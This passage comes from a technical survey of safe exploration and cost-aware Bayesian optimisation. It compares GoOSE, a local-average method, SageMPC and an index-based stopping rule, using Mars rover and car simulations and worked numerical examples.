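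Costs enter in Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. They start from an existing algorithm that ignores safety, such as one that searches for the best settings of a machine. Their method, GoOSE, works on a finite set of candidate points joined by edges, and keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the points that are safe with high probability. The optimistic set contains every point that might still turn out to be safe. GoOSE then proceeds as follows:

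1. The existing algorithm proposes a point $x^\star$ from the optimistic set.
2. If $x^\star$ is in the pessimistic set, the learner evaluates it.
3. Otherwise, the learner ranks the uncertain points by the cost of the cheapest path from each of them to $x^\star$ through the optimistic set. It picks the one with the cheapest path among those that a measurement at some safe point could certify.
4. Among the safe points that could certify this target, it measures the most uncertain one.
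5. It repeats the last two steps until it has either certified $x^\star$ or ruled it out. In the second case, the existing algorithm proposes another point.

The user assigns each edge a positive cost, which can be small between points that are close together or informative about $x^\star$. The learner uses these costs to decide what to investigate, but they are not the costs of taking measurements. If two safe points could certify the same target, the method measures the more uncertain one, even if measuring it costs ten times as much.

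For any ranking, with high probability every measured point is safe, and the number of measurements has an upper limit that depends on the desired accuracy, the kernel and the size of the region that the learner can safely reach. If all points have the same rank, the method reduces to one from 2016, which explores the whole region.

### What goal-directed exploration saves

Turchetta and colleagues first tested GoOSE on random functions, 40 on a line of 200 points and 10 on a grid of 25 by 25. It came close to the best safe point sooner than two methods that explore the edge of the safe set whether or not this helps find that point. The difference was larger on the grid, where the safe set has more edge to explore. In these tests the function to maximise was also the safety function, so every measurement gave information about both. The results may differ when the two functions are separate.

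They then had a simulated rover look for a safe path to a goal on real terrain maps from 16 sites on Mars. The maps were 100 to 150 cells wide, with 10-metre cells. The rover can climb slopes of 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25. The table gives averages over 64 scenarios, relative to the 2016 method, which does not use the goal. The last column shows results for a method that Wachi and colleagues published in 2018.

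| Relative to the 2016 method | GoOSE | Wachi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needs the fewest measurements, but its exploration route has about 18 times the cost of the route from Wachi and colleagues' method. Turchetta and colleagues expected this, since Wachi and colleagues' method minimises the cost of the route, while GoOSE, their own method, minimises the number of measurements. Wachi and colleagues' method takes about 14 times as long to compute each step, and it may never find a safe path even if one exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest ranking points far from the rover lower, but they do not test this. Before the rover sets out, they fit the kernel to 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on each map, so exploration starts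 with good general information about the terrain.

### Paying for travel

A rover pays for every move between measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, derive a limit on the total number of moves. Their agent knows how it moves on a finite set of cells $\mathcal S$, but not which cells are safe. It repeatedly picks a target cell, walks there by the shortest safe route and measures. Exploration ends after at most

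$$D \cdot |\mathcal S| \cdot N$$

moves, where $D$ is the longest shortest route between two cells in the safe set and $N$ is the number of nearby measurements that guarantee the desired accuracy at a cell. The reasoning is short. No cell can be a target more than $N$ times, because by then it is known accurately enough, and no trip takes more than $D$ moves.

They replace the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a local average of the readings within a distance $\lambda$. The error at a cell is at most $L\lambda$, which accounts for how much $q$ may vary within that distance, plus a noise term that shrinks with more readings. With the settings of their 20 by 20 test grid, this bound is 0.33 after one nearby reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. The bound never falls below $L\lambda = 0.08$, however many readings the agent collects.

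An error limit of 0.10 takes $N = 97$ readings. If the whole grid is safe, $D$ is 38, and the formula gives an upper limit of almost 1.5 million moves. Actual runs need far fewer, because every reading also gives information about the neighbouring cells.

The agent always picks the most uncertain target, however far away it is. Suppose the only two uncertain cells lie at opposite ends of a corridor, 20 moves apart, and each needs ten readings. After each reading, the other cell is more uncertain, so the agent walks back and forth and makes 380 moves. It would need only 20 if it took all ten readings at one end before walking to the other. The greedy rule for linear systems has the opposite fault.

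The main advantage of the local average is speed. A Gaussian process needs computing time that grows with the cube of the number of readings, so ten times as many readings take about a thousand times as long. The local average needs only a few sums per cell, and the time to update them after a new reading does not depend on how many came before. Murali and colleagues compared their method with one based on Gaussian processes, on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain where slopes above 29 degrees count as unsafe:

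| | Local average | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the later reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Certified safe cells, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |

The last row cannot be right as it stands. A 40 by 40 grid has 1,600 cells, and one sixth of them are unsafe, so at most about 1,330 could be certified correctly. Murali and colleagues do not explain the figure, and their claim of nearly three times as many safe cells depends on it. They also carry over $L = 0.08$ from the artificial grid, so the guarantee applies to this terrain only if the slope near the limit of 29 degrees changes by no more than about 3.6 degrees from one cell to the next.

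The method saves computing time, but Murali and colleagues acknowledge that it expands the safe set more cautiously and takes more iterations. This tradeoff is good for a rover with a slow processor if moving uses few resources, but bad if each move or measurement uses many.

### Exploring without a grid

A car has to follow a curve that it can steer and needs room to brake, so it cannot jump from one grid cell to the next. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) assumes known nonlinear dynamics in continuous time and an unknown safety function, which is modeled as a Gaussian process. Before each measurement, the method plans a trajectory of length at most $T$ that leads to the measurement location and then back to a set where the system can stay safely. The whole trajectory has to lie in the region that is safe with high probability.

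Requiring a way back excludes some systems. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can turn in only one direction. It would have to approach an obstacle to learn about it, and once it has detected the obstacle, it cannot turn back. For a car, the way back can be short, since any safe place where the car can stand still will do, so the plan only has to include braking.

The next measurement has to be at a place where the confidence interval is at least $\varepsilon$ wide. As long as the noise and the kernel meet standard conditions, there can be at most $n^\star$ such measurements, where $n^\star$ is the largest whole number with

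$$\frac{n^\star}{\beta_{n^\star}\gamma_{n^\star}} \le \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2\ln(1 + \nu^{-2})}.$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the square of the factor that multiplies the standard deviation. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the right side and raises the limit on the number of measurements at least fourfold. If the system can move between any two points of the set it returns to in at most $T_c$, the total exploration time is at most $n^\star(T + T_c)$. Unlike the limit of Murali and colleagues, this one does not depend on the number of cells in a grid.

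The full algorithm, SageMPC, heads for the best point that might still be safe. It measures at the uncertain place closest to that point, then replans from there instead of going back first. In 40 simulated runs with a simple wheeled robot in 10 environments, all versions explored everything they could reach safely, and replanning after each measurement made them faster. A simulated car drove through three unknown environments without touching an obstacle. In the hardest one, it took 146 measurements and had to explore almost the whole area to get around a large obstacle.

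Each plan requires solving a nonconvex optimisation problem. One iteration of the solver took about 10 milliseconds on average, and the longest solution took 259 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many robots. But the solver finds only local solutions. A suboptimal plan is still acceptable if it meets all the constraints. However, the theorem requires proof that there is nothing left to explore, and the solver's failure to find a plan does not prove this.

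The program also checks safety at only a finite number of moments along the trajectory, 25 steps for the car, while the theorem requires safety at every moment. Prajapat and colleagues replace the theorem's margin with a fixed one of $\sqrt3$ (about 1.7) standard deviations, and Turchetta and colleagues use 3. The absence of collisions in the simulations is evidence about these simpler settings, which the theorems do not strictly cover.

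### Dividing improvement by price

None of these methods asks whether a measurement is worth its price. That question belongs to cost-aware Bayesian optimisation, where a learner searches for the lowest value of an unknown function $f$, such as the error rate of a machine learning model, and pays $c(x)$ for each evaluation. Let $y^\star$ be the lowest value found so far. The expected improvement at $x$ is

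$$\mathrm{EI}(x; y^\star) = \mathbb E\bigl[\max(y^\star - f(x),\, 0)\bigr].$$

A popular rule evaluates the point with the highest expected improvement per unit of cost, $\mathrm{EI}(x; y^\star)/c(x)$.

This ratio can mislead. Suppose the best value so far is a loss of 10, and only two tests are available:

- Test A costs 1. With probability 0.5 it finds a loss of 7, and otherwise no improvement.
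- Test B costs 5. With probability 0.7 it finds a loss of 0, and otherwise no improvement.

The expected improvement is 1.5 for A and 7 for B, or 1.5 and 1.4 per unit of cost, so the rule chooses A first. With a fixed budget of 5, the learner then has too little left for B, and its expected final loss is 8.5. Choosing B instead would have used the whole budget and reduced the expected loss to 3.

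Without a fixed budget, the learner wants to minimise the final loss plus everything it has paid. If A succeeds, the expected improvement from B falls to $0.7 \times 7 = 4.9$, which is less than B's price, so the learner stops at a total of 8. If A fails, the learner runs B and ends with an expected total of 9. Starting with A therefore gives an expected total of 8.5. Starting with B gives an expected total of 7.85, because the total is 5 if B succeeds and averages 14.5 if B fails and the learner then runs A.

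For independent tests like these, the problem is the Pandora's box problem without order constraints, and it has an optimal rule. Each test gets an index $g$, the value at which its expected improvement would just equal its price:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x; g) = c(x).$$

For A, $0.5(g - 7) = 1$ gives an index of 9. For B, $0.7g = 5$ gives about 7.14. The learner runs the test with the lowest index, so it correctly begins with B. It stops when no remaining index is below the best value found. The index works because, unlike the ratio, it measures how good the current best value would have to be before the test stopped being worthwhile.

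The ratio may also have no maximum when costs can approach zero. In the two-coordinate linear system where the greedy rule got stuck, a query at $(1-\varepsilon, \varepsilon/2)$ reveals the whole second column of the matrix at a cost of $\varepsilon$. The information is the same for every positive $\varepsilon$, so the information per unit of cost grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

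### When to stop paying

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, turn the index into a stopping rule for functions whose values at different points are correlated. After each evaluation, the learner updates its model and stops if

$$\mathrm{EI}(x; y^\star) \le c(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that it has not evaluated}.$$

This is the same as stopping when no index is below $y^\star$, or when no ratio is above 1. The rule therefore works for learners that choose by either index or ratio.

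Improvement and the resources spent on it have to be in the same unit. Someone who would spend 1,000 seconds of computing time to improve accuracy by 0.01 should multiply the time in seconds by $\lambda = 10^{-5}$. Where no such exchange rate exists, Xie and colleagues derive one from a budget $b$. If the first evaluation uses $C$ of the budget and leaves an expected gap of $U$ to the best possible value, then $\lambda = U/(b - C)$ keeps the expected spending within $b$, although a single search may still exceed it.

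They prove that the expected total of final loss and payments is never higher than if the learner had stopped after its first evaluation. The rule continues the search only while the next evaluation's expected improvement is at least as large as its price, so over the whole search the expected improvement is at least as large as the expected payments. The guarantee is modest, since a learner that always stops after one evaluation also meets it, but many other stopping rules fail it in the experiments because they keep buying evaluations whose price exceeds the improvement they bring. The proof assumes that the learner's model of $f$ is correct.

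Xie and colleagues tested the rule on random functions in one and eight dimensions, with 50 repetitions each. In eight dimensions it came close to the best stopping time in hindsight. They also compared combinations of a choice rule and a stopping rule for tuning machine learning models on 35 datasets. Choosing by index and stopping by their rule was among the best three combinations on 60% to 74% of the datasets, depending on $\lambda$, and was the best on 20% to 29%. On a second benchmark with three image datasets, it did well on one and somewhat worse on the other two, probably because the model did not fit.

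In practice, the rule can stop the search too soon because the model changes a lot during the first evaluations, so Xie and colleagues do not allow stopping during the first 20. In the eight-dimensional tests, they also average the stopping signal over 20 evaluations. These safeguards are a small burden for a search with hundreds of evaluations, but 20 evaluations is far more than the two to four queries it took to learn the linear systems in earlier sections.

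### Combining prices with a safe set

Xie and colleagues study the ratio, the index and the stopping rule without a safety constraint, so the learner may evaluate any point of a fixed search space. The simplest way to add safety is to apply these rules only to points in the current safe set.

The guarantee still holds after this change. Its proof requires only that each point's expected improvement, given the data so far, was at least its price when it was chosen, so it does not matter that other points were unavailable or that the set of available points grew between rounds. A learner that chooses and stops within its safe set is therefore no worse off on average than if it had stopped after its first evaluation.

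But it may stop much too early. Like the greedy rule for linear systems, it ignores the points that a query could make available. Suppose the best loss so far is 10, and nothing in the safe set can improve on it. A query at the edge of the set costs 1. With probability 0.8 it certifies a new point, where an evaluation costs 1 and gives a loss of 2. The rule stops immediately, with a total of 10. Querying the edge first gives an expected total of

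$$1 + 0.8 \times (1 + 2) + 0.2 \times 10 = 5.4.$$

GoOSE offers a way around this because it can add safety to any existing algorithm, including one that accounts for prices. That algorithm would choose among all points that might be safe, so it would propose the point with a loss of 2. GoOSE would then make the query at the edge to certify that point. Turchetta and colleagues prove that the existing algorithm ends up making the same choices as if it had known a suitable safe set from the start. But nobody weighs the cost of the certifying queries against the improvement. If certification took ten queries at a price of 1 each, the expected total in the example would be 14.4, which is worse than stopping at 10.

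The results of Prajapat and colleagues suggest a third combination, which is closer to the greedy rule for linear systems. Their limit on the number of measurements holds for any choice of places, as long as each is safe and has a confidence interval at least $\varepsilon$ wide. They use this freedom to measure near the goal. A learner could use it instead to pick the cheapest safe query that is informative enough:

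$$\text{minimise } c(x) \text{ subject to } x \text{ safe and } u(x) - l(x) \ge \varepsilon.$$

In the first numerical example, suppose a query at $x$ costs $0.1 + |x|$. The cheapest safe query is always the seed, so a learner that minimized only cost would repeat it forever. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the rule excludes the seed after the first reading, and the cheapest remaining query is 0.23 away. The threshold serves the same purpose as the mixing share in Algorithm 1 and involves a similar trade-off. A small $\varepsilon$ keeps each step cheap, but the learner may need many steps, while a large $\varepsilon$ takes fewer steps but may never certify points where $q$ is positive but smaller than $\varepsilon$.

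This rule keeps the high-probability safety guarantee, the limit of $n^\star$ measurements, and the guarantee of full exploration up to accuracy $\varepsilon$. The total cost is therefore at most $n^\star$ times the price of the most expensive safe query. This does not bound how much the total cost exceeds that of the cheapest complete plan. Even the single-step problem is harder than for a linear system, because neither constraint is convex in general.
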